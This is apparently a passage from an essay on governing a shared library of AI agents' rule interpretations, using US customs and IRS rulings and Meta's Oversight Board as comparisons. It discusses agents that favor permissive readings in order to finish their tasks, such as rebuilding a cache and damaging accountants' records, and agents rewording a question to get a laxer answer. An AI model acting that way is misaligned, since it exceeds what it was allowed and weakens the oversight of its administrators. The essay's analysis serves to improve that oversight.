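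In a lawsuit, the other side would argue for the stricter reading and could appeal if it lost. When an agent decides whether to rebuild a cache, nobody represents the accountants, and they may not learn about the decision until their figures no longer add up.

Uneven correction of errors can make a library too permissive even if the agents have no bias. Suppose they write ten entries wrongly marked ALLOW and ten wrongly marked ASK. Needless requests for approval annoy staff, who get eight of the wrong ASK entries corrected. A wrong ALLOW usually goes unnoticed until it does damage, so staff find and correct only one. The library then has nine wrong ALLOW entries and two wrong ASK entries. Ding and colleagues cite research on a related drift, in which routine interactions gradually weaken the points at which an agent has to ask for confirmation.

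How strongly agents favor themselves is uncertain. He and colleagues found that models mostly leaned towards broad readings, which would produce more ASK entries, but those models were judging chatbot replies and had no task of their own to finish. The shop could test for the bias by giving the same facts to two groups of instances, one that has to finish the rebuild and one that only has to say what the rule requires. If the first group chose ALLOW more often, the difference would show the effect of having a task at stake.

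### Who should write and approve entries

One remedy is to have a separate instance write the reading. It has no rebuild to finish, so it has less reason to prefer ALLOW. The shop could also have one instance argue for ALLOW and another for ASK before the writer decides, so that someone argues against ALLOW. But copies of one model may share a misreading, and the writer still depends on the first agent for the facts. That agent might not mention that the accountants use the figures, perhaps because it never checked.

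Confirmation by the administrator is the only remedy that adds authority, since she can say what the rule was for. It also takes the most work, and she may start to approve entries without reading them closely if nearly all of them are fine. Many assistants skip this step. Ding and colleagues report that, of 2,050 audited memories from real use, the systems had created 96% without the user's authorization.

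Making new entries provisional takes much less work. A new ALLOW entry could stay within the project where an agent wrote it, much as new items in Team Memory start out private, and lapse after 30 days unless the administrator confirms it. If she falls behind, agents go back to asking. The search tool has to enforce these limits, because an agent that sees an entry labeled "provisional" may follow it anyway. Provisional status does not correct a wrong reading, though, and agents in that project can still do damage by following it during those 30 days.

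These remedies can be combined by dividing up the fields of an entry:

| Field | Who fills it in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The agent doing the task | It has inspected the database, and others can repeat its queries. |
| Rule version, writer and retrieved entries | The library software | Nobody could later tell a false value from a true one. |
| Draft outcome and reasons | A separate instance | It has no task to finish. |
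| Confirmed or provisional | The administrator | She has authority over the rule. |

Outsiders may also try to plant entries, so the shop should restrict who can write to the library at all.

When an agent attempts an undefined action, the system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe refuses it and shows it to an operator, who can then add a definition. The system keeps one row for each type of action instead of one for each attempt, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise fill the table. The shop could likewise list each unclear question once in the administrator's queue, with a count of how often agents have asked it, and she could start with the most common ones. Her answers should go into the library automatically. Otherwise the readings that led agents to ask would remain only in chat messages, and the library would contain mainly readings that let them proceed.

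## Customs rulings issued by many offices and kept in one database

Importers have long asked customs officers the kind of question that agents would submit to the administrator's queue. They pay duty according to a tariff, which lists a rate for each category of goods, and many products arguably fit more than one category. The American tariff had more than 9,000 categories when a government lawyer described it at oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Mead Corporation*. A company unsure which category applies can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP, formerly the Customs Service) for a written ruling before shipping. CBP keeps the rulings in a public database, and its officers at every port must follow them.

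### From a request to the database

The rules for requesting a ruling are in eCFR's *Part 177—Administrative Rulings*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A request takes this path:

1. The importer writes a letter describing the goods, including what they are used for and how much of each material they contain, and sends a sample if possible. The letter must disclose whether any customs office has already considered the same transaction, as far as the importer knows.
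2. Customs returns or sets aside incomplete requests and refuses hypothetical ones. If it is leaning against the importer, it may agree to a meeting first.
3. Customs issues a letter that names the category.
4. Within 90 days, it publishes the ruling or opens it to public inspection, leaving out trade secrets.
5. When the goods arrive, the importer attaches the ruling to the paperwork or mentions it. The port office checks that the goods match the description, and then applies the ruling.

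The database is the Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS). According to its entry in the government's data catalog, *CBP Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS)*, users can search by keyword and follow links between each ruling and any that modified or revoked it. Base's *CBP Rulings Search*, a commercial copy, lists more than 220,000 rulings.

In the customs process, the importer supplies the facts, a specialist decides, and a third person who did neither compares the description with the actual goods. The shop has no equivalent of this last step so far, because the instance that retrieves an entry also judges whether its own case matches.

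### Whom a ruling binds, and for which goods

A ruling binds all customs staff until Customs modifies or revokes it. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a classification ruling applies only to articles identical to the sample or to the description in the letter. Officers may cite its principle in other transactions with the same circumstances, but under the regulations other importers should not rely on the ruling.

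A customs ruling is binding for identical goods and, in practice, roughly persuasive for similar ones. STR's *Classification Changes Finalized on Pool Loungers, Fabric, Vehicle Lifts* reports that when CBP reclassified a type of car lift, it cited an earlier finding that similar lifts are not hoists, because they push a load up with arms or platforms instead of pulling it with a rope or chain and a hook.

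This is narrower than Horty's result model, in which a precedent also binds in stronger cases. If the shop had adopted the customs rule, the sales page entry would have bound agents only when they rebuilt that cache under the same conditions. The agents that dealt with monthly totals, commissions and the search index would each have had to give their own reasons, though they might still have made the same mistake.

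If a port officer thinks a ruling is wrong, the officer's office must send its objections to Headquarters before it makes a final decision on the goods, and must tell the importer that it has done so. An agent that doubts a confirmed entry could do the same.

### A bunny basket and two bunny handbags

Officers who apply the same words to similar goods still reach different results. In July 1989, the New York office classified three novelty handbags from Thailand, one shaped like a duck and two like bunnies, as textile handbags with a duty of 20%. In December 1990, Headquarters ruled on a polyester Easter basket with a rabbit's head, ears and feet, and placed it in a leftover category for "other made up" textile articles. The basket ruling also revoked, in general terms, any earlier rulings that clearly conflicted with it.

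The handbag importer's lawyer wrote to Customs in July 1993, asking it to apply the basket ruling to the handbags. Headquarters agreed that November in CBP's *Revocation of NYRL 842871* (1993). It found the goods substantially identical and moved the handbags to the basket's category, where the duty was 7%. It also decided that the New York ruling had lost its force in December 1990, because the general sentence in the basket ruling had revoked it.

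So for almost three years, an officer who looked up the handbag letter would have found a 20% ruling that was no longer valid, and could not have learned this from the letter itself. It is easy to overrule entries with a general sentence, but somebody still has to find and mark each one. If the shop's administrator wrote that her new ASK entry "replaces all inconsistent entries", the old ALLOW entries would keep appearing in searches.

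The conflict came to light because somebody had money at stake. The difference in duty on $100,000 worth of handbags is $13,000, enough to cover some legal research.

Another dispute, over garages sold as kits with a steel frame and a plastic cover, shows how far readings of one tariff can diverge. A port had classified the garages as plastic articles, the importer thought they were prefabricated buildings, and six older rulings had treated similar carports as tents. Headquarters took up the importer's protest partly because rulings at different ports might be inconsistent. It decided in CBP's *Application for Further Review of Protest No 3501-2012-100089 and 3501-2012-100099* (2015) that the garages were steel structures, which are duty-free. The tent rulings had already lost their force through a court decision about gazebos in March 2012, three years before the Headquarters letter that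 listed them.

An importer that notices such a conflict can file a petition showing that two ports treat substantially similar goods differently, without waiting for a dispute over its own goods to reach Headquarters. Customs then publishes a notice, accepts comments for 15 days, and has another 15 days to remove the inconsistency or explain why there is none.

### Changing a ruling that is in force

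Three weeks after the handbag decision, Congress made it harder to change rulings. The table compares section 1625(c), as printed in govinfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, with the regulations that implement it.

| Step | Statute | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling in effect for less than 60 days | No public notice required to revoke it | Customs notifies only the person who received it |
| Comments on a proposed change to an older ruling | At least 30 days from publication | 30 days |
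| Final decision | Published within 30 days after comments close | The same, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Start of the new classification | 60 days after the final decision is published | The same, but an importer may choose to start on the day of publication |

With the shortest comment period, the process takes between 90 and 120 days. Recent notices follow this timetable closely. STR's *CBP Proposes to Change Classification of Aromatherapy Item, Aircraft Part* (2026) reports proposals published on July 1, with comments due by July 31. STR's *CBP Revises Classification of Foot Warmers, Bed Frames, Medical Devices* (2026) reports final changes published on July 29 that applied from September 27, 60 days later. One of them raised the duty on electric foot warmers from 2.7% to 7%, so the delay gave importers two months to bring in stock at the old rate.

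Customs can lose in court if it skips these steps. It had ruled that an importer's white sauce was a sauce, but years later issued a notice reclassifying the product as a dairy spread, which raised the tariff by about 2,400%. The importer paid the duty on one shipment and sued, arguing that Customs had revoked the ruling without following section 1625(c), and the courts restored the old classification (*Int'l Custom Prods. v. United States*, Justia, 2014).

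It is less clear that the comment period catches many mistakes. Nobody commented on the proposed revocations for knit jackets in the Customs Bulletin (2010), for clutch parts in a 2016 CBP notice, or for toddlers' training pants in a 2024 CBP notice, though these three examples are not a proper sample. In 1999, nobody commented on a proposal about blankets either, although it relied on CBP's disputed belief that the blankets were woven. CBP learned of the dispute only after it had published the final decision, during the 60 days before the change took effect. This delay gave people a second chance to object, which may matter more than the comment period when they pay attention only to final decisions.

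The statute regulates how Customs changes a ruling but gives no criteria for when to change one, as slides in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Customs Administrative Ruling Process* point out. The regulations let Customs revoke a ruling that is in error or "not in accord with the current views of Customs". The shop's administrator could likewise revoke an interpretation that was wrong or that did not match the administrator's current views.

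A trade court judge decided in 2024 that the procedure protects only rulings and decisions that Customs had to publish or open to inspection (Trade Law Daily, 2024). Importers without a ruling can get similar protection if Customs has treated their goods the same way across the country for two years. But an officer must have decided the question, so shipments that Customs processed quickly without examining them do not count. This would be a good rule for the shop too. Forty rebuilds that nobody reviewed show only that nobody stopped them, so they should not count as an established practice.

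### Day planners and the force of law

Between 1989 and 1993, Customs repeatedly let in day planners, which are ring binders with a calendar and space for notes, free of duty. In January 1993, it reclassified the ones imported by the Mead Corporation as bound diaries, which carried a 4% duty. Customs explained little in its first letter. After Mead protested, Customs sent a second letter, using a dictionary to argue that a diary can be a book with printed dates for jotting things down and that a ring binding counts as "bound", and Mead sued.

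When the case reached the Supreme Court, the justices decided only how much weight judges owe to the agency's view that a day planner is a diary. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute if Congress had given the agency authority to settle the matter. The government wanted courts to defer to customs rulings in the same way.

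The majority refused. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Mead Corporation* (2001) gives several reasons why rulings lack the force of law:

- Nothing in the statute suggested that Congress wanted Customs to make law through rulings.
- The trade court reviews classifications independently.
- Customs does not generally invite public comment before it issues a ruling.
- A ruling is conclusive only between Customs and the importer who received it.
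- Forty-six offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 rulings a year, and the majority called the idea that they were producing law at such a rate "self-refuting".

The opinion adds that most of the letters contain little or no reasoning and only describe the goods and state the category.

Courts still give rulings some weight. Under an older precedent, *Skidmore*, that weight depends on how persuasive the ruling is. Judges consider how thoroughly the agency looked into the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. Mead's case went back to the appeals court, which rejected the diary classification under this test too, according to Lexplug's *The Mead Corporation v. United States*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but judges may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive.

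A customs ruling binds the agency's own officers, but a court can reject it. Similarly, the administrator of the shop's library could make an entry binding on every agent, but a customer who sues over a refund, or an outside auditor, would not have to accept it.

The *Skidmore* factors also seem a sensible guide to how far an agent should trust an unreviewed entry, but they work less well for entries written by language models. A long, careful letter from an official is a sign of effort, but a model can write five tidy paragraphs for a bad reading as easily as for a good one. Consistency with other entries is also little evidence of correctness if later agents copied the earlier ones, as in the cascade of ALLOW entries.

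Justice Scalia, who dissented alone, would have asked only whether the ruling was the agency's authoritative position. He saw no necessary connection between a procedure's formality and the authority to decide what the law means. The majority may have had the better argument for courts, since a port office is an unusual place to make law. But Scalia's test fits better inside the shop, because even a one-line entry from the administrator has more authority than an agent's thorough analysis.

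### Choosing the friendliest office

Because forty-six offices could classify the same product differently, importers also had a reason to ask the most lenient one. American rules reduce this risk. Importers must say whether another office has considered the same transaction, classification requests now normally go to a single specialist division in New York, and Headquarters can review any ruling.

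National authorities apply the European Union's common tariff, which makes rulings harder to centralize. These authorities issue rulings called binding tariff information, which bind the customs authorities of every member state as well as the company that holds the ruling. Before issuing a new ruling, an authority must search a shared database to check that it is consistent with existing ones. Under the Union Customs Code, a ruling is valid for three years.

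A mistaken ruling lapses at the end of the fixed period even if nobody notices the mistake. An American ruling can stay in force for decades, as did the 1996 ruling on clutch parts that CBP revoked after its 2016 notice. The drawback of expiry is that companies have to apply again and may get a different answer. The duty to search helps only if the officer finds the relevant rulings, and it is easy to miss one that describes a similar product in other words or another language.

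Making every ruling valid everywhere also raises the reward for finding a lenient office. Suppose each of the 27 national authorities had an independent 5% chance of wrongly choosing the category with the lower duty. The chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. A company that could ask all of them and keep the best answer would usually get the low rate throughout the EU. Even if it can ask only once, it can use a public shared database to see which authorities have been lenient with similar goods.

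The same incentive exists with physical inspections. The European Court of Auditors' *Customs controls* (2021) describes uniform controls as necessary to keep fraudulent importers from targeting entry points with weaker controls. The audit did not cover tariff rulings, so it does not measure how often companies choose an office for its leniency.

An agent system makes shopping around much easier. Customers can repeat a refund request until some instance agrees, and an agent that gets a strict reading from one instance could reword the question slightly and ask another. Customs relies partly on importers to disclose earlier requests, but the shop's software can look up the order number or the database table, find the earlier refusal, and send any second request to the administrator instead of a new instance.

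### An importer is not an agent

The comparison between customs and agents is weakest where it depends on importers to contest rulings. An importer can appeal an unfavorable ruling to a higher level within Customs, which must consider the question afresh, and can later protest and go to court. American producers can petition when they think Customs charges too little duty on a competitor's imports, so someone has a reason to look for mistakes in either direction. In the shop, customers will contest wrong refusals but have no reason to report a refund they shouldn't have received. The accountants do have a reason, so the shop could let them search the library and file something like the customs petition when two entries seem inconsistent. Nobody outside the company cares about caches.

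Timing is another difference. Importers request rulings before their goods arrive, so Customs can take its time, and a mistake found before shipment does little harm. An agent usually meets an unclear rule in the middle of a task, more like a port officer with a container already on the dock. The eCFR rules cover that case separately. The port office first tries to settle the question from published rulings and court decisions. If those don't settle it, the office can ask Headquarters for internal advice, which Customs must publish or open to inspection within 90 days, as with a ruling. Headquarters may decline if answering would delay the goods too long and the importer can still protest afterwards. The shop could copy most of this procedure, but not the last part, because a protest cannot restore deleted records.

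The shop could also collect some questions in advance. Customs refuses hypothetical requests, presumably because they would use up its specialists' time, but agents can read through next month's planned work overnight and list every step where a rule seems unclear. The administrator could then answer these questions before any instance has to stop and wait.

Customs rulings and a library shared by AI agents differ most in volume. At the time of *Mead*, each office issued about 220 to 330 rulings a year, or roughly one per working day. PolicyRisk's *CBP Extends Paperwork Requirements for Administrative Rulings* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that 262 people or companies a year send requests to Headquarters and that each request takes 20 hours to prepare, which keeps trivial questions away. If a thousand instances each wrote one entry a day, they would produce 365,000 a year, far more than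 all the rulings in CROSS. Even after the shop merged near-copies, there would probably be too many for the administrator to read, so the shop should store only readings that are likely to matter again.

High volume also makes a slow revocation dangerous. If agents follow an entry 50 times a day, a 120-day procedure would allow 6,000 more decisions under a reading that the administrator already thinks is wrong. The delay protects importers, who may have ordered goods and set prices based on the old rate, but agents have no such plans. When a database reading changes from ALLOW to ASK, the shop should apply the change immediately. When it changes from ASK to ALLOW, the shop can wait a few weeks for objections. If customers could see a refund reading, some may have relied on it when they bought something, and the shop should honor the old reading for purchases those customers made before it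 announced the change.

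## Published tax rulings and outside review of readings

Customs puts its rulings online, so importers and their lawyers can compare them and complain when two conflict. The equivalent at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is the letter ruling, a written answer to a taxpayer who asks how the tax law applies to a particular transaction, usually before it takes place. Until the 1970s, the IRS released each letter only to the taxpayer who had asked for it. Congress then opened the rulings to the public and, in the same law, barred people from citing them as precedent.

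### A library that only the staff could search

The IRS kept old rulings as a working precedent library, but taxpayers could not search it. A court decision reprinted in Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings* describes the filing system. Rulings of no lasting interest were kept for four years in a file arranged by taxpayer. The others went into a permanent file arranged by section of the tax code, with an index of cards that usually summarized them.

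A few outsiders knew much of what the IRS's private rulings contained, because tax specialists told each other about the rulings they obtained. Less specialized lawyers and their clients heard nothing. The Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1976) records an example that Martin Ginsburg, who chaired the tax section of the New York State Bar Association, gave at a Senate hearing in 1975. At the section's annual meeting two years earlier, tax lawyers had described their recent rulings, at least two of which departed sharply from earlier practice. The head of the IRS, who had arrived early, took notes. He later remarked that he had learned more about his agency's current ruling policies that morning than in the previous six months in Washington.

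Critics called this secret law and suspected that well-connected taxpayers got better answers. Ginsburg thought the complaint about secrecy was justified and the suspicion of favoritism mostly wasn't, but he accepted that the public would want to check.

In February 1972, Tax Analysts and Advocates, a nonprofit group led by the lawyer Thomas Field, asked the IRS for two unpublished letter rulings and eight technical advice memoranda on a tax deduction for mining companies. In such memoranda, IRS headquarters tells a local office how to treat a particular tax return. The IRS refused, according to Tax Notes (2000), and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. In *Tax Analysts and Advocates v. IRS* (1974), the appeals court in Washington held that letter rulings were interpretations the agency had adopted, so the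 IRS had to disclose the two the group had requested. The court did not require the IRS to disclose the memoranda, because another statute protects tax returns.

Field's group then sued for the rest of the letter rulings. The trial court agreed that the act applied but delayed the rulings' release while the Supreme Court considered whether to hear a similar case (*Tax Analysts & Advocates v. IRS*, 1975, on Justia). Congress settled the question in 1976 by adding section 6110 to the tax code.

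### What section 6110 opened and what it hid

The new section covers both letter rulings and technical advice memoranda. According to the text in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6110 Public inspection of written determinations*, a ruling becomes public in four steps:

1. The IRS issues the ruling and notifies the taxpayer that it intends to publish it, with certain details deleted.
2. A taxpayer who wants more deletions, and has failed to persuade the IRS, has 60 days from the notice to petition the Tax Court, anonymously if appropriate.
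3. Unless there is a court case, the IRS opens the edited text 75 to 90 days after the notice. It can wait up to 270 days longer if the taxpayer has not completed the transaction and has a good reason for the delay.
4. Anyone can then request the background file, including the taxpayer's original letter. Anyone can also ask a court to release more, and whoever wants to keep the information secret has to justify it.

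The deletions cover names, addresses and other identifying details, as well as trade secrets and confidential business information. An IRS manual tells staff to replace dates that might identify the taxpayer with symbols or general periods such as "3 months". If staff deliberately leave in details they should have deleted, the taxpayer can recover at least $1,000.

Because published rulings omit names, readers cannot see whether a taxpayer with political connections received a suspiciously favorable answer. If anyone other than the taxpayer, the taxpayer's representative or IRS staff contacted the agency about a ruling, the published copy must therefore give the date of the contact and the kind of person who made it. Anyone can then ask a court to reveal the taxpayer's identity, and the court must do so if the evidence reasonably suggests undue influence. The shop could similarly note in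 an entry when, for example, a sales manager had contacted the administrator about it.

The IRS also withheld letters that denied or revoked tax exemptions. According to an IRS document, the appeals court in Washington rejected this practice in 2003 because secrecy would prevent the public monitoring that the 1976 law was supposed to allow. A library that published only its ALLOW entries would have the same defect, since nobody could compare the people who were refused with those who were favored.

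Disputes about other kinds of guidance went on for decades. In Tax Notes' *Tax Analysts Urges Rejection of IRS's Argument Against Disclosure of Two-Hour Advice*, Tax Analysts accuses the IRS of concealing various forms of guidance for nearly forty years. Tax Analysts publishes tax information, so it has an interest in obtaining such documents, but concealment is a real risk. If the shop had to publish only documents labeled "entry", its staff could put awkward readings in emails instead. A duty to publish should therefore cover any reading that agents or staff use to decide cases.

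### Why publish a reading and deny it force

Under section 6110, nobody may use or cite a published ruling as precedent unless the Treasury provides otherwise. The regulation in LegalFix's *Section 301.6110-7* keeps this ban for most taxes.

Ginsburg's main reason was speed. If a ruling bound the IRS in every similar case, officials would feel obliged to get it right the first time and would add more layers of review. Taxpayers often need an answer before a deal closes, and a late one is useless. He therefore accepted some mistakes in return for quick rulings, provided the IRS could correct its position later. A taxpayer who had relied in good faith on a mistaken ruling would normally keep the benefit.

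Field told the same Senate Finance Committee hearing that the IRS had a more basic problem than secrecy, the lack of a body of precedent that everyone could rely on. He wanted the agency to build one. Without it, cautious taxpayers had to request their own "insurance" ruling on a question the agency had already answered, in case its position had changed. He admitted that senior officials would have to review rulings with precedential force, which might require more staff.

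Who is right depends largely on how often a question comes up. Suppose the shop's administrator needs three minutes to answer one agent's question and 30 minutes to write an entry careful enough to bind every agent. The entry saves her time only if the question comes up more than ten times. For a rarer question, she should give a quick answer that doesn't bind the other agents.

The deletions are another reason for caution, because a lawyer reading an edited ruling may not be able to tell whether a missing amount or date would distinguish it from a client's case.

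Tax lawyers use the rulings anyway, because a ruling helps them predict how officials are likely to decide, whether or not it binds anyone. Robert W. Wood, a tax lawyer, describes them as some of the most important "authority" the IRS produces. Even before Congress opened the files to the public, courts could give weight to a consistent series of rulings. In *Hanover Bank v. Commissioner* (1962), the Supreme Court held that taxpayers could not rely on rulings issued to others, but treated those rulings as evidence of how the agency understood the statute.

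A ban on citing entries would probably restrain AI agents even less. In the refund experiments, recorded outcomes influenced DeepSeek even though the prompt told it to apply the written criteria. If the shop wants an entry to have no influence on agents, it has to exclude the entry from their search results, though people can still read it on a website.

Decisions that set no precedent can also serve as tests of how well language models reason about rules. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of such test problems, uses decisions by an office that reviews US immigration cases. Most of the office's non-precedent decisions apply existing law to particular facts, so they make good test questions. Because the law changes, each problem includes the legal authorities that governed the case. Outside researchers could use a published library in the same way to find out which models misread a rule.

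### A board that can overrule the company

Publication lets outsiders point out a mistake, but the IRS decides whether to correct it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has given an outside body, the Oversight Board, the power to reverse some of its decisions. The Board began taking cases in 2020 and chooses which ones to hear. Cases come from Meta and from users who have already appealed to Meta and lost. At first, users could only ask the Board to restore posts that Meta had removed. Since 2021 they have also been able to ask it to remove other people's posts that Meta left up, so someone has a reason to report each kind of mistake.

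Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days but does not have to follow them. In 2023, for example, the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts.

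Meta is also supposed to apply a Board decision to any identical content it finds in a parallel context, as far as technically and operationally feasible. This resembles the American rule that a customs ruling covers identical goods. Under the Board's charter, members are supposed to treat earlier decisions as highly persuasive in cases that are only similar.

In a 2022 case, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited images, and its software removed every copy it matched. The Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won, but each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The shop could avoid this by linking every appeal to the entries behind the decision and automatically suspending an entry once, say, three customers have won appeals against decisions that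 relied on it.

The Board hears only a tiny share of user appeals. In 2023 it received roughly 400,000 and issued a little over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision in about nine out of ten of those cases, but it selects difficult and important ones, so this isn't Meta's general error rate. Anyone can check whether Meta has restored a post after a ruling, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether Meta has changed how it enforces a policy.

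An outside board would make sense for the shop's refunds, where customers have their own interests. It would make less sense for the database rule, because the administrator knows its purpose better than any outsider.

### Proposals for AI systems

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), law professor Gilad Abiri proposes involving outsiders earlier, in writing the rules. Companies such as Anthropic currently write the principles on which they train their models, and Abiri argues that this gives the principles little democratic legitimacy. Under the proposal, each country's public would help write and approve them, and an "AI Court" would then interpret them.

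Someone who believed an AI system had violated a principle could sue. Suppose a lending system refuses applicants from minority neighborhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court would decide whether this violates a principle of fairness and add its ruling to a public repository. Developers of the most powerful models would have to train them on the principles and the case law. A model could also cite the precedents behind its decision, so a person who disagreed could argue that the precedent was wrong or that the new case was different.

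Abiri thinks case law is better suited to training and evaluating new models than to controlling models already in use. Choosing cases, debating them and adding them to training data takes a long time, and a company cannot keep retraining a model after releasing it. He also doubts that courts could easily review individual decisions made by opaque systems. A model trained on precedents could still rely on them after its release, and new disputes would provide material for later models.

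The argument about time is only partly convincing. A good precedent takes a long time to make, whether a model learns it in training or looks it up. But agents that search a library can use a new ruling on the day the court issues it, without retraining. Abiri bases the idea of AI case law on Chen and Zhang's work, and their system looks up cases when it decides. The strongest reason for delay is that a bad ruling would also reach every agent on the first day. A court could deal with this by letting urgent rulings take effect at once but having developers wait longer before training on them, because a lesson learned in training is hard to withdraw.

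Relying on a model's own citations is riskier, because they may not reflect what influenced the model. People contesting the decision would need the software's record of what the model had retrieved. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and leaves open how small countries could enforce it against companies that operate worldwide.

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington seek outside judgments for their case repositories before a precedent takes effect. They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In six online workshops in August 2023, legal experts considered five kinds of reply, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. According to the researchers' poster, the workshops produced 28 details that would affect which reply was appropriate, such as where the user lives.

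GPT-4 then wrote variations of the questions by changing one detail at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate each reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same thing, with a separate rating for each. The poster lists a pilot of this step as future work, so its preliminary results cover only the experts. They are good evidence that experts can say which facts matter, but they don't show whether the public would agree on the outcomes.

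Disagreement among raters would be a problem for the method, since if half give a reply 1 and half give it 5, the average of 3 matches no rater's view. Feng and colleagues also suspect that questions on which people have no firm opinion make weak precedents. Leaving these questions out would make the repository more reliable, but it might remove some of the borderline questions where a chatbot most needs help.

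*Governance by Design* (2026) is about large numbers of agents that belong to different owners and deal with each other over the internet. It calls for a formal route of appeal, a registry of precedents to keep interpretations consistent, and a human panel for cases that agents or jurors escalate. The jurors would stake money and belong to a decentralized autonomous organization, a group whose voting rules run as software on a blockchain. Users, operators and affected communities would have representatives in a separate forum.

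If jurors lose staked money whenever they vote against the majority, each would do best by guessing how the others will vote, and a published precedent would make that guess easy. Jurors might follow a bad precedent because each expects the rest to follow it. This resembles the shop's cascade of ALLOW entries, except that here even a juror who was certain of the right answer would have a reason to vote for the wrong one. Rewarding jurors for decisions that the human panel later upholds would reduce the problem, but the panel would have to review a good sample of cases.

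A related proposal uses separate agents to set the terms of a task, carry it out and judge the result. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) argues that a single agent should not plan, act and evaluate its own work, which is also a reason to have a separate instance write the shop's readings. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, describes a system from the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, and illustrates the design with an imagined cross-border payment.

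### Privacy and exploitable readings

Deleting a customer's name may not hide who the customer is. A refund entry that mentions a mobility scooter, a small town and the week of a flood could let neighbors identify the customer. But the shop cannot delete every unusual fact, because the decision may have depended on one of them.

For business information, Ginsburg proposed keeping the facts that were vital to the ruling and removing whatever identified the taxpayer. The shop could go further and publish only the factors from its fixed list. The public version might read "mobility aid; delivery late because of weather; refund requested three days after the deadline", without the town or the date. Somebody would still have to check for combinations of factors that fit only one customer. For a few very sensitive entries, it may be impossible to hide the customer and keep the reason, and these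 should stay unpublished.

People who want money they are not owed will also read the library. If an entry allows a late refund when the parcel arrived wet, more customers may falsely claim that theirs did. This is a serious objection to publishing readings that depend on facts only the customer can know. It is much weaker when the shop can check the fact itself, as Steam can with hours of play.

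Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a determined customer can send the same request with different stories until one works, then share the result online. The tax lawyers at Ginsburg's annual meeting exchanged rulings in much the same way, which left out people without specialist advice. If the shop published its reading, an honest customer with a wet parcel would know that the damage is worth mentioning. The shop could also require a photograph and keep its methods for detecting fakes secret.

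A reading can also be exploitable because it is wrong. If an entry lets agents rebuild any cache that has a backup, even an untested one, someone could use it to destroy records. Security researchers commonly report such a weakness to the company first and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. The shop could likewise hold back entries on security for a few months, much as section 6110 postpones publication while a transaction is unfinished. Keeping those entries secret permanently would protect the shop, but it would also prevent outsiders from catching mistakes in them.

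### Too many entries and too few objectors

If a thousand instances each wrote one entry a day and a person spent five minutes editing each entry for publication, the work would take more than 30,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time employees. Publishing only the 1% of entries that agents follow most often would take about 300 hours. Software could suggest which private details to delete, but a person should check the suggestions, since a customer cannot undo the release of those details.

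The IRS makes a similar distinction. It must permanently keep rulings with significant reference value but may dispose of the others three years after publishing them. The shop should not rely only on its staff's judgment of what matters. Ginsburg noted that the officials who chose which rulings to publish sometimes missed that one was new or commercially important. Counting how often agents follow an entry is a more objective measure, but it misses a rarely used reading that could do great damage.

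Outsiders have limited attention too, and nobody commented on several of the proposed customs changes. AI tools may now cause the opposite problem, since one person can use them to generate thousands of plausible objections in an afternoon. The shop could group objections by entry and by argument so that duplicates don't add to the administrator's work.

Section 6110 lets anyone go to court to see more of a ruling, but it creates no right to contest what the ruling says about the tax. Ginsburg opposed giving outsiders a role while the IRS was preparing a ruling, arguing that this would turn each request into a small town meeting and cause long delays. Field suggested a compromise in which the IRS would publish one-line announcements of its most important pending questions and invite comments. He guessed that $100 million to $200 million a year depended on one such question, the tax treatment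 of spending on offshore drilling rigs. The oil industry had already sent the government what amounted to a legal brief on it, but the public had no such opportunity.

An agent's permissive readings need outside review most, since nobody who benefits from them will complain. The shop could let anyone comment on a published reading but promise a reasoned reply only to those the reading affects, such as customers, the accountants and companies that sell through the shop. Consumer groups could object on behalf of customers who don't know that an agent relied on a published reading in their case. Abiri similarly expects civil society groups and companies would bring many of the cases before an AI court.

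### Three levels of access

The shop could publish whole entries, publish edited summaries, or show the library only to auditors.

| | Whole entries | Edited summaries | Auditors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find a bad reading | Anyone | Anyone, if the summary keeps the deciding facts | The auditor |
| Risk to customers' privacy | High | Moderate, because combinations of facts can identify people | Low |
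| Help to dishonest customers | Most | Some | Little |
| Work for the shop | Little per entry | Several minutes per entry | Little per entry, plus the cost of the audit |
| Can an affected customer argue back? | Yes | Usually | Only through the auditor |

Whole entries are suitable for publication where the facts are harmless, as with readings of a public website's posting rules that quote only public posts. *AgentCity* (2026) goes furthest toward full publication. In its design, human adjudicators sign each binding decision with a secret key, and any outsider can reconstruct the history from a public blockchain log. This makes decisions hard to hide, but it also makes a record hard to delete if it turns out to contain someone's medical details.

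Auditors can see the private facts and can look for mistakes that nobody has a reason to report. If 5% of entries are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a library has 10,000 entries and the only bad one guides half of all decisions, a random sample of 60 entries has only a 0.6% chance of including it. A random sample of 60 decisions would almost certainly include some that relied on it. Auditors should therefore sample decisions and trace them back to the entries they relied on. They may still miss a bad reading of a refund rule that any regular customer would recognize, and if the shop pays them, they may hesitate to report the errors they do find.

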